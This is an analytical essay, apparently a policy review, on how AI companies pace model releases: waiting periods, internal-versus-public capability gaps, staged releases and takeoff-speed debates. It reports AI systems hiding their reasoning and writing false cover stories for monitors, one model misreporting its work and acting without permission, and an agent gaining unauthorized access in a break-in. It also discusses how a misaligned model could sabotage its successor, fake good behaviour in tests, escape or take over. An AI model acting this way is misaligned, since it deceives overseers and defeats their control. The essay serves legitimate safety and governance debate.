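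Two dozen is a lot of sources for a story like this, but it is not a survey. Readers cannot tell how many of them work at either company, have used the models or hold each opinion, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The claim about capability has some public support. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years. There is much less public evidence about whether the companies can control such models.

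The sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If this is true, it also undermines the safeguards. Waiting until a model passes its safety tests helps only if the tests reveal how it will behave elsewhere. A model that misleads its testers might pass without being safe, and more months of the same testing would not change that.

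### The jump that waiting stores up

The main drawback of holding a model back is that the next release will be a bigger step. According to Zeff, OpenAI will work on the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable, rather than release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its users will therefore go from GPT-6 Astra to a model at least one step beyond GPT-6.1 Astra. If both steps are of average size on the ECI, users will get a 4.7-point increase at once instead of 2.3 points twice.

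Rivals' releases shrink this jump, so the objection is strongest when the leading companies all hold back together, as many supporters of restriction want.

What the company delays also matters. If it stops releasing models but keeps improving them, its next release will include all the improvement made during the wait. If it stops improving them too, the jump stays the same size however long it waits. Anthropic's pretraining delay falls between these two cases. Rojas notes that smaller-scale research continues, and that Amodei expects this to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Better methods will accumulate while the large training run is on hold, which is a mild form of overhang. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Leicht (2026) thinks a full pause would be a blunder if development then resumed in a worse position, and prefers adjusting the speed of development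 to how well institutions are coping.

### What could make the wait worthwhile

A larger jump later does less damage if people use the time to prepare. The gap model from the last section can show how much preparation is enough. Monthly steps caused a total harm of 12 when defences gained 1 a month. Suppose a company holds everything back until the twelfth month, and defences gain *p* a month during the wait and 1 a month after release. The gap on release is then 12 − 11*p*. If *p* is 0.5, the gap is 6.5 and total harm is about 114, more than nine times as much as with monthly steps. The two policies cause equal harm when *p* is about 0.83, so holding back is better only if people prepare more than about five-sixths as fast without the model as they would with it.

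It seems possible to strengthen classifiers before a model's release, since a company can pay people to attack them. It also seems possible to fix flaws in important software by then, if the company gives defenders early access. Schools and most employers are very unlikely to adapt before release, because they won't have used the model. Holding a model back therefore looks much better as protection against technical misuse than as a way to soften economic disruption.

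A staged release, in which selected partners get the model first, is a compromise. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have done this. The best-known example is Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Early access lets defenders prepare with the real model, which raises *p*, but it helps less with misalignment. GPT-6.1 Astra would have misreported its actions to trusted partners too, although with fewer users the damage would have been smaller and easier to trace.

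A company could also decide never to release some abilities. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to The Next Web. The public gets most of the model's abilities through an ordinary release, and doesn't face a later jump in the blocked areas because the company does not intend to open them. But this method depends on how well the blocking works, and Anthropic stopped releasing new frontier models in November because its classifiers were not good enough.

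Mills describes a more drastic version, in which companies keep their best models in-house for good and sell only products built with them, for example in science or business. The public would never face that jump, but the companies would keep a growing advantage over everyone else. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If only one company held back, it might also only delay the jump. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so others would probably have the same ability within a year unless a law or agreement stopped them.

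### Critics who want a longer stop

Some critics accept the argument for holding back but think Anthropic has barely acted on it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, that the six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the group's model somewhat underestimates the delay, but even one several times as long would last only days or weeks. He believes that a very low risk requires many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international agreement.

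In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) is harsher. In September he had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the only safe thing is to stop. After the November essay he changed the 50 to 85. He was criticizing Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on the next. He calculates that even if six more generations of Claude remain before the point of no return, the promise would add 84 days, whereas Amodei had said that the world could use an extra year or two.

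Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic takes the opposite view in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk. It used to promise to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It changed this promise because the overall risk depends on several companies, so one company's restraint may not make the world safer.

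A reader called RogerDearnaley put numbers on the disagreement in a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If things go well 80% of the time when Anthropic leads and 60% when somebody else does, stopping alone is the worse choice, provided a rival simply takes Anthropic's place. But stopping might also persuade the others to stop. If a general halt would go well 95% of the time, stopping alone would be the better choice as long as it had more than a 57% chance of bringing one about. Few people would put the chance that high, but the threshold falls quickly for anyone who thinks Anthropic's odds are worse than 80%.

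Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks they are worse. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he says Amodei merely asserts that careful work will also be enough for much stronger systems, and he calls Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate".

### Critics who distrust the companies

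Other critics see holding back as a business strategy. The blogger Trent argues in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", and that Anthropic uses existential risk as marketing. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway.

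Outsiders cannot yet rule that out. The rise in the share price doesn't settle the question of motive, because investors may reward sincere caution too. Moving more than 100 people off its model-building teams would also be expensive for Anthropic, and the embedded evaluators should be able to see whether it has done so.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit for scrapping the model but does not think a private company should decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also welcomed OpenAI's decision, according to the Science Media Centre, but wants independent oversight. He warns that companies could capture regulation for their own benefit.

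Delay can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Brockman complains that restrictions make defenders lose time, and Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. A delay of six weeks probably has little effect on medical research, particularly while existing models stay available. But if AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, some patients would die because of the pause of many years that Lifland and Häggström might accept. The case for such a pause depends on the risk of catastrophe being large enough to outweigh those deaths.

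## The case against a gap between internal and public models

A company that holds a model back from the public can still use it as a research assistant, unseen by outsiders, to help build a stronger one. If the company repeats this a few times while the public keeps using the old model, the big jump in capability will have happened inside the company before any release.

AI has begun to speed up AI research to some extent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models. People still direct the work, and Amodei says models cannot yet build their successors without human help but could in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei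 outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

The worry predates these models. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that internal use could pose unacceptable risks of misuse and misalignment, and that developers should not treat a model as safe merely because they have not released it. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier and forecast them before training.

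*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from the AI Futures Project, warns that a company could use a model internally to develop a more capable one, then release the successor, which would take over if it were able and inclined to. The takeover would come after the release, but the internal model would already have shaped the successor's goals. Checking only the successor may be too late, because a model capable of a takeover could probably also fake good behaviour in tests or escape. The post therefore advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It adds that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 could widen the gap by making public release harder while internal use continues, though it is far from certain that such laws do more harm than good.

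### Patel's rule

Two days after Amodei's November essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposed a rule to address this worry in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. Amodei had proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop a stronger one. Patel's rule would bar companies from using a model to help build its successor until the public had used the model for at least 90 days.

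Patel's rule would let companies take the time they need over safeguards before releasing a model, and the public version could refuse to help with weapons, cyberattacks or even frontier AI research. But Anthropic could not have used Mythos for its own AI research unless Fable, the restricted public version, was also out.

Axios reported that some insiders think the best internal models are too dangerous to release. Patel answers that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model to the public, it should trust them even less when the model is building its successor. A misaligned model doing that work could poison the successor's training data or leave weaknesses in the sandboxes meant to contain it.

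Patel also expects the gap to grow if nobody intervenes. If progress doubles in speed, a public model that is still two months behind will be twice as far behind in ability. Patel also thinks companies have reasons to delay releases. A release takes a lot of tedious work on classifiers, interfaces, cloud partnerships and legal review, plus training in skills that AI research doesn't need, such as slide design. Releases may also become unpopular once models can do whole office jobs, which Patel says has not happened yet. And a company that expects to make most of its money by reaching superintelligence first has less reason to care about this year's sales.

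The forum post *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel's main evidence for this, a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic now accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from under 10% in the first six months of 2026. By the letter's estimate, training, experiments and in-house use of Claude together take up over 70% of the company's computing power. If these figures are right, customers already get less than 30% of that computing power.

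But companies also face pressure to release their models. Anthropic went public in November, and The Straits Times points out that investors want it to release models. As long as rivals are only a few months behind, a company that withholds its best model will lose customers to them. Patel's forecast is more convincing for a company with a long lead than for one in the present race.

### Whether the public test is the right test

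Patel's comparison mixes two risks. Public release mainly raises the risk of people misusing the model. In internal research, the users are employees, and the main risk is what the model itself does with its access to code, training data and computers.

A model can pass one test and fail the other. If it does exactly what its user asks and has a weak classifier, it would be dangerous if a terrorist used it but fairly safe if an Anthropic engineer did. A model that refuses every question about pathogens but secretly tampers with training data is more dangerous to the engineer than to the public.

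Patel replies that the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. If its monitors can't catch a user making a bioweapon, Patel argues, they can't catch a rogue swarm of agents in the data centre either. The two sets of problems overlap somewhat, but I don't think the first is a subset of the second.

A company could be bad at building bioweapons classifiers but adequate at monitoring an internal model for sabotage. The classifier has to withstand strangers who can try thousands of prompts, whereas the internal monitor can read the model's logs, and staff can hold a suspicious change until someone has looked at it.

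So it matters why the company held the model back. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because it misreported its work and acted without permission, and both faults would be worse in a model that was building its successor. Anthropic paused its general releases because of its misuse classifiers. That reason is much weaker evidence that the models are unsafe for research. A regulator could adopt a narrower version of Patel's principle and bar a company from using a model for AI research if it withheld the model because of the model's behaviour.

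Patel also hopes to learn about a model's safety from the 90 days of public use. AdamYedidia finds the essay very convincing overall but doubts that a trouble-free release would be strong evidence that a model is safe for research. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would sabotage its successor, and a 30% chance that public use would expose such a model. If public use reveals no problem, the chance that the model would sabotage its successor falls only to about 15%. If public use had a 90% chance of exposing such a model, it would fall to about 2%.

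Patel's own exemption makes the first case more likely. If the public version refuses to do frontier AI research, users never see how the model behaves when it does that work. They could still find more general faults, such as false reports about finished tasks, and it is better to find these in ordinary work, such as editing a spreadsheet, than in the training of the next model.

### How large the gap has been

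METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, includes a chart of AECI scores for public and internal models. The chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton used the chart to calculate the gap between internal and public capabilities for each day from late February to late September 2026. That period starts with an early version of Mythos Preview and ends with an internal model labelled Model 4.

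The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 if the calculation accounts for the period when Fable was rolled back. Another variant of the calculation gives 4.5.

Before the speed-up that METR found, AECI rose by 13.6 points a year, so a 5-point gain took a little over four months. At 1.9 times that rate, it takes a little over two months, so a two-month head start now gives about the same capability lead as a four-month one did before.

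The average gap doesn't show how large the gap gets. The gap opens when staff get a better model and closes when the public gets an equally good one, so an average of 5 points could mean a constant gap of 5 points or a gap of 10 points half the time. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos internally on 24 February and had still not released Mythos to the public four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. However, dprkay noticed that two internal models on METR's chart have the same dates as public ones, and their scores differ from those by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. That is about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year, the steeper trend dprkay uses.

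Differences that small could be noise, since the error bars are very large. An average difference of 5 points over seven months is harder to dismiss as noise, but it comes from a handful of models at one company. The average also leaves out other companies' models, so the public was less far behind if OpenAI or Google offered a better one. The data stop in September, before Anthropic paused its general releases, so the gap may well be larger now.

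### The proposed waiting periods

Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research and development. Other proposals set a waiting period, with or without a public release. The table applies each proposal to an imaginary model that a company finishes on 1 January 2027, registers with an auditor the same day and releases on 1 March.

| Proposal | Start of the wait | Length | Banned during the wait | First day of research use |
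|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary rule | End of training | 14 days | Research to improve future models | 15 January |
| Amodei's proposed law | End of training | 60 to 90 days at first | Research to improve future models | 2 March to 1 April |
| annawang's proposal | Registration with an auditor | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing | 11 January to 1 April |
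| Brinton's proposal | No fixed wait | Until public release | Internal research and development | 1 March |
| Patel's proposal | Public release | 90 days | Building a successor | 30 May |
| AI Futures Project's idea | End of training | Nine months | AI research | 1 October |

Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one its chief executive, Amodei, recommends for everyone. According to Constantin, Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. METR's standard evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, which leaves little time to act on the results.

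The forum user annawang (2026) makes the most detailed proposal, in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. For each checkpoint it wants to use, it sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the weights. It then tests that checkpoint for the required number of days before staff can use it for anything else. If the weights change, the hash no longer matches, so the developer cannot register one model and deploy another.

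Training can continue during the wait. annawang considered banning that too, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and that better methods would accumulate during the delay and cause an overhang. The rule applies once any checkpoint in a model family is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a developer can't avoid it by making many small improvements.

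Amodei's rule bans internal use for research on the next model, while annawang's bans nearly all internal use. The broader ban burdens the company more but is easier to check, because nobody has to decide whether a programming task counts as such research.

The rules that start when training ends don't require a company to release anything. A company could wait 60 days, then use the model for research while keeping it from the public for a year. These rules slow capability growth, but only Brinton's and Patel's proposals tie a company's research to the models the public has.

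### How much time a wait would buy

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how AI speeds up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

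The effect is small because research continues during the wait. The company uses the best model it has already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one. A much cruder calculation than theirs shows why this matters. If the wait is *w* days, and research with the old model goes at a fraction *r* of the speed it would with the new one, each generation arrives later by

w × (1 − r)

days. If research stopped completely during the wait, *r* would be zero and a 60-day wait would cost 60 days per generation. Häggström's figure of 84 days for Anthropic's promise works this way, as six generations of 14 days each. But if the old model allows 80% of the new one's speed, a 60-day wait costs only 12 days per generation, or 72 days over six generations.

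The answer therefore depends on how many generations remain and how much each one speeds up research. If each new model doubles the speed, the 60-day wait sets research back 30 days per generation. If computing power or human judgment is the bottleneck, new models speed up research only a little, so the wait matters little, but recursive self-improvement is also less of a threat.

The formula stops working when developing a generation takes less time than the waiting period. The company would then finish the next model before it could use the current one, so it would have to do all the work with an older model. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits this situation best. The rule has little effect at first and more as development speeds up.

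In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting produces about 2.6 days of delay when the wait is 14 days, and 2.1 when it is 60. At the lower ratio, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. Patel's rule keeps the model in the table out of research for 149 days, which would produce a delay of about ten months. These are rough extrapolations. A company could shorten Patel's wait by preparing the release while it was still training the model. It could also postpone the work that most needs the new model until the wait was over.

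A wait also gives testers time to find faults before the model has influenced its successor, and this benefit doesn't depend on how long the wait delays superintelligence. annawang would lengthen the wait over time because some problems, such as those involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory, take longer to show up in more capable models.

### Rivals, defenders and enforcement

If companies have to release a model before they can use it for research, their rivals can use it for research too, or train on its answers. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, because it speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's lead, but still guesses that the benefits are greater. A public version that refuses to help with frontier AI research would prevent some of this, but rivals could still train on its answers to ordinary questions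 about code or mathematics.

America's lead over China makes this harder. Amodei puts it at no more than six to twelve months, so a delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of it if Chinese companies did not slow down too. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Brinton also thinks his rule would let America keep its lead.

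Someone could steal the model's weights under any of these rules, because the weights exist once training ends. A thief who took them on the first day of a waiting period could use the model for research immediately, while the company still had to wait. A waiting period therefore makes good security more important.

The rules could also delay defensive work. Annawang's broad ban would stop a company from using its newest model to look for security flaws in its own systems, which OpenAI did with Astra after the Hugging Face break-in. In an emergency, the auditor could approve the early use of one checkpoint to deal with a specific incident, but this exception would not cover routine security work. Amodei's narrower ban would allow that work.

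A different problem with Patel's rule is that it would tempt a company in a close race to cut short defenders' early access to a model, or to rush its safeguards. Companies now sometimes give defenders a model before anyone else, but *Beware delaying public deployment* does not count such a limited release as public, and Patel's 90 days start only at public release. Each week of early access for defenders would therefore delay the company's own research by a week.

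All the rules are hard to enforce from outside. A company can use a fingerprint to prove that a particular model existed on a particular date, but not that no employee used an unregistered one. An auditor would need access to the company's computer logs, or staff inside the company. METR wanted much stronger protections for whistleblowers so the public could be confident companies were following their policies.

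A public release is easier to verify because anyone can see whether it has happened, but they may not be able to tell whether the public version is close enough to the internal one. Patel accepts Fable as the public counterpart of Mythos, although Fable blocks requests in several fields. Unless a law limited how much a company could restrict the public version, the company could release a heavily restricted one, wait 90 days and then use the full model for research.

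## The view that the size of a release matters little

Waiting periods, staged releases and frequent small updates all control when people can use a model. Two groups think this effort is largely misplaced, for different reasons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI changes the world only as people and organisations learn to use it, which takes decades, so even a very large release has gradual effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the danger comes from building a system that could defeat human control, and that reaching such a system in small steps doesn't make it safe.

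### Effects follow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sudden improvement in the laboratory does not lead to a sudden change in the economy. They accept that AI methods may improve suddenly. They also expect AI to have large effects, since by "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet.

Narayanan described four stages between the two in a July keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

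| Stage | Example from software | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models get better at writing code | Computing power, money, research ideas |
| Products | Companies build coding agents | Reliability, links to other systems |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to work with the agents | Habits and skills |
| Adaptation | Firms make their own software instead of buying it (a guess) | Organisations, jobs and laws |

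A release can bring a sudden advance in AI methods, and a company can turn that advance into a better product within hours by putting the new model into a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already use. But people still need time to change how they work, and organisations need longer. When factory owners first got electricity, they replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electric power let them rearrange the whole factory around the production line.

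Software engineering illustrates why a bigger jump in capability may add little. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If a project takes 100 hours, 33 of them coding, a model that makes coding ten times faster reduces the total to about 70 hours. A far better model that codes instantly would score much higher on a coding benchmark, but it would reduce the total only to 67. This holds only while people do the other two-thirds of the work, and a sufficiently general model might do much of that too.

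### Adoption and jobs in 2026

The early figures on use support Narayanan and Kapoor. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. According to an article in the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used a reasoning model on any given day nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered them, but GPT-5, which chose a model for the user automatically, then increased their use dramatically. So one release can speed up early adoption a lot if it removes a decision that users had been failing to make.

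Besides habit, Narayanan's keynote cites unreliability as a reason for slow adoption. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks might always succeed on the same 70%, so a firm could hand those over. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which would make it useless for unsupervised work. Most benchmarks give both agents the same score. When Narayanan's team measured models that three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy had risen dramatically, but reliability had risen by only five to ten percentage points.

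The labour market looked calm in 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson rejects the pair's views on safety but agrees with them about jobs. They recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that Thompson pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. The evidence on individual occupations is less clear. The 2025 essay lists translators among the few groups with substantial job losses, but the 2026 keynote describes their employment as more or less stable.

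Steady employment is useful evidence about release size, though it doesn't prove that adoption is slow, because people may adopt AI quickly and find more work to do with it. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the best public models gained roughly 25 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no visible shock to total employment. If firms have barely begun to reorganise around this progress, releasing it all on one day would probably not have eliminated many more jobs in the first few months. These figures are a poor guide to the effects of a model that could do a whole office job unsupervised, because the public has never had one.

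Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI feels different from earlier technologies. People adopted the internet slowly because computers were expensive and connections were poor, and they learned as they went. A new AI ability now reaches everyone at once, so people must constantly decide whether to use it. With a very large release, they would have to make many of those decisions at the same time.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users. As a counterexample, it cites the chatbot Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. Grok's developer briefly took it offline, and millions of people then went back to asking it questions. This shows that people will use unreliable AI for casual purposes, but not that a hospital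 would let it treat patients. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by another critic, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but does not accept that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

### Where slow adoption gives no protection

A criminal who downloads a model doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a change in the law. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their 2026 essay that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse relies instead on the claim that defenders can benefit from the same abilities at least as much as attackers.

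Their view has a good precedent in automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone has been able to download these tools for years. Defenders use them too, with better access to their own systems, and software has become more secure. But the pair admit that earlier transitions were painful. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are still poorly defended.

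Those are the conditions in which the size of a release should matter. In the earlier model of gaps and defences, a single large jump does the most harm when defences are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. Their 2025 essay lists sudden increases in offensive ability and the release of open-weight models among the shocks that society should prepare for. In 2026 they granted that good testing before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They doubt that restrictions help for long, because they put open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones. They therefore give release timing considerably more weight for cyberattacks than for jobs.

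Their argument about loss of control also relies on gradual adoption. They distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what its surroundings let it do. In their example, a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job. They argue that organisations give AI more responsibility only as it proves itself, so a sudden gain in capability need not bring a sudden gain in power. *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter when it was called AI Snake Oil, concludes that there is no critical point at which people can no longer control AI.

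This argument is weaker for AI companies, which can give a new model access to their code and computers as soon as it is ready, long before a hospital would consider using it. Agents can also gain access that nobody gave them, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, and that it would not lead to superintelligence anyway, because better technical design cannot remove limits in the outside world. For example, a faster AI researcher doesn't shorten a clinical trial. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it". *At a glance* lists an essay from August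 arguing that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, though the essay draws on only two case studies and is early evidence. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed makes the possibility of self-improvement more pressing.

### The argument from a critical level

Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, start from the possibility that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

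1. Above some level of ability, AI systems could defeat any human attempt to stop or correct them.
2. Below that level, people survive the failures of AI and can learn from them. Above it, one serious failure could kill everyone.
3. Developers can therefore test their safety methods only below the level, but the methods must work above it at the first attempt.
4. Methods that worked below the level may well fail above it, because a system that could win a conflict with humans is in a new situation.
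5. Approaching the level in small steps does not remove that difference.

On this view, a series of small, successful releases does not make it safe to cross that capability level, and developers should not build a system above it until they have strong reasons, beyond past success, to expect their methods to work there.

A dishonest cashier illustrates the fourth premise. The cashier may never steal while the manager is watching, so years of correct takings are weak evidence about the first night alone, even if the manager left the shop one step at a time. A defender of the book makes the general point in a comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, arguing that even if failures progress continuously from survivable to fatal, the lessons from the survivable ones still need to carry over.

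None of the five premises requires fast progress. Yudkowsky also disagrees with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about whether progress will be abrupt, but someone who sided with Christiano could still accept all five.

### What small steps could still reveal

Suppose the critical level were 185 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the best model today scored 169. A developer that improved by 2.3 points a step would cross that level with its seventh new model, and one that made a single 16-point jump would also cross it once. But the gradual developer would already have studied a model at 182.8, whereas the other would have studied none above 169.

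How much that helps depends on why a model's behaviour changes. If faults grow steadily with ability, the model at 182.8 is an excellent guide to the next one. If a model behaves well because it predicts that a takeover would fail, a model two points higher could take over instead. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and each could be true of different faults.

Small steps might also provoke a failed takeover attempt, which would serve as a warning. A system with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected a stronger system with different goals to replace it soon. If three models in a row were in that position and each had a 20% chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A single large jump would skip these weaker models and give no such warning. This is an advantage of small steps only if people notice the attempt and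 stop. They would still have to work out how to make a system safe when its chance of taking over was 95%.

Smaller warnings have had some effect: OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, and Amodei called for a slowdown after the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI and Anthropic are still developing stronger models.

The essay *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects to the idea of a single fatal threshold. The book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a greater reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone. The essay argues that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest that development works this way, and that the book describes accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but not the reactors that worked or the crews that returned safely.

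The successes show that engineers can sometimes get things right in conditions they could not fully rehearse. The appeal to experience is weaker, because releases below the threshold would seem equally safe whether or not the threshold existed. For the same reason, safe experience isn't evidence for the threshold either, so Yudkowsky and Soares need independent reasons to think that current methods will fail above it. Premise 4 is only that they *may* fail, which is enough to make the crossing a gamble but not to justify the book's title.

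### Resilience or a stop

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong, whatever the cause. For cyberattacks, that means using AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying people who report flaws in their software. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They also want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement.

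Little of this has happened. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected of society's defences against AI. In their May essay, the pair blame this partly on the number of people who have to cooperate, since a president can restrict a company by decree but cannot secure every hospital that way. Until someone does that work, the pair's own reasoning strongly supports giving defenders access before a large release.

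Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. Lifland also favours a pause and a deal with China, but if talks failed and China were determined to race, he thinks America should resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. He supports waiting periods as a way to slow research, and expects Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

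Both programmes include some of the same measures, such as better security and outside scrutiny of AI companies, but they conflict over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing them, because wide access helps defenders and prevents a few companies from controlling AI. They acknowledge that if uncontrollable superintelligence is possible, this policy could help unleash it.

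## Whether progress will come in small steps: fast and slow takeoff

The case for releasing AI in small steps assumes that companies will have models of intermediate ability to release, and that people will have time to learn from them before much stronger ones arrive. A release schedule cannot make either assumption true. AI might skip the intermediate levels, or pass through them in a few weeks. People who study AI risk have argued about this since at least 2008, usually under the name "takeoff speed".

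### What counts as slow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. According to AI Impacts, a research group, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one lasts minutes to days.

Paul Christiano proposed a different test in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The world economy now takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. A five-year takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition but could be slow by Christiano's.

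History mostly fits Christiano's pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when estimates of output are very rough.

Economic output may be a poor guide to how fast AI itself is improving, though. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that gradual technical progress could have little effect on the economy until AI is close to transforming it. Suppose that people produce 100 units a year, AI produces 1, and AI can replace people in any job, so total output is the sum of the two. If AI's output grows tenfold every year, the total goes from 101 to 110, then 200, then 1,100. AI's growth rate stays constant, but the economy's rises from 9% in the first year to 450% in the third, which counts as a fast takeoff under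 Christiano's test.

In this example the dividing line is just under threefold growth a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the revenue growth of frontier AI companies at about 4.1-fold a year, though revenue differs from output and this growth may not last. Still, the economy could go through a fast takeoff without any single model exceeding the trend, so we can't use Christiano's definition to predict how big the steps between models will be.

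### Why progress might be gradual

Christiano's main argument is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one. If a very powerful AI system would transform the world, a slightly weaker one would be nearly as useful, so somebody will probably build and sell it first.

Competition makes this more likely. If a company could raise the money to train a system capable of taking over the world, another could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a weaker system and made a fortune. With many companies looking for such opportunities, few large gaps should remain. Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are a big exception to the usual pattern, but thinks the arguments for an exception in AI are much weaker.

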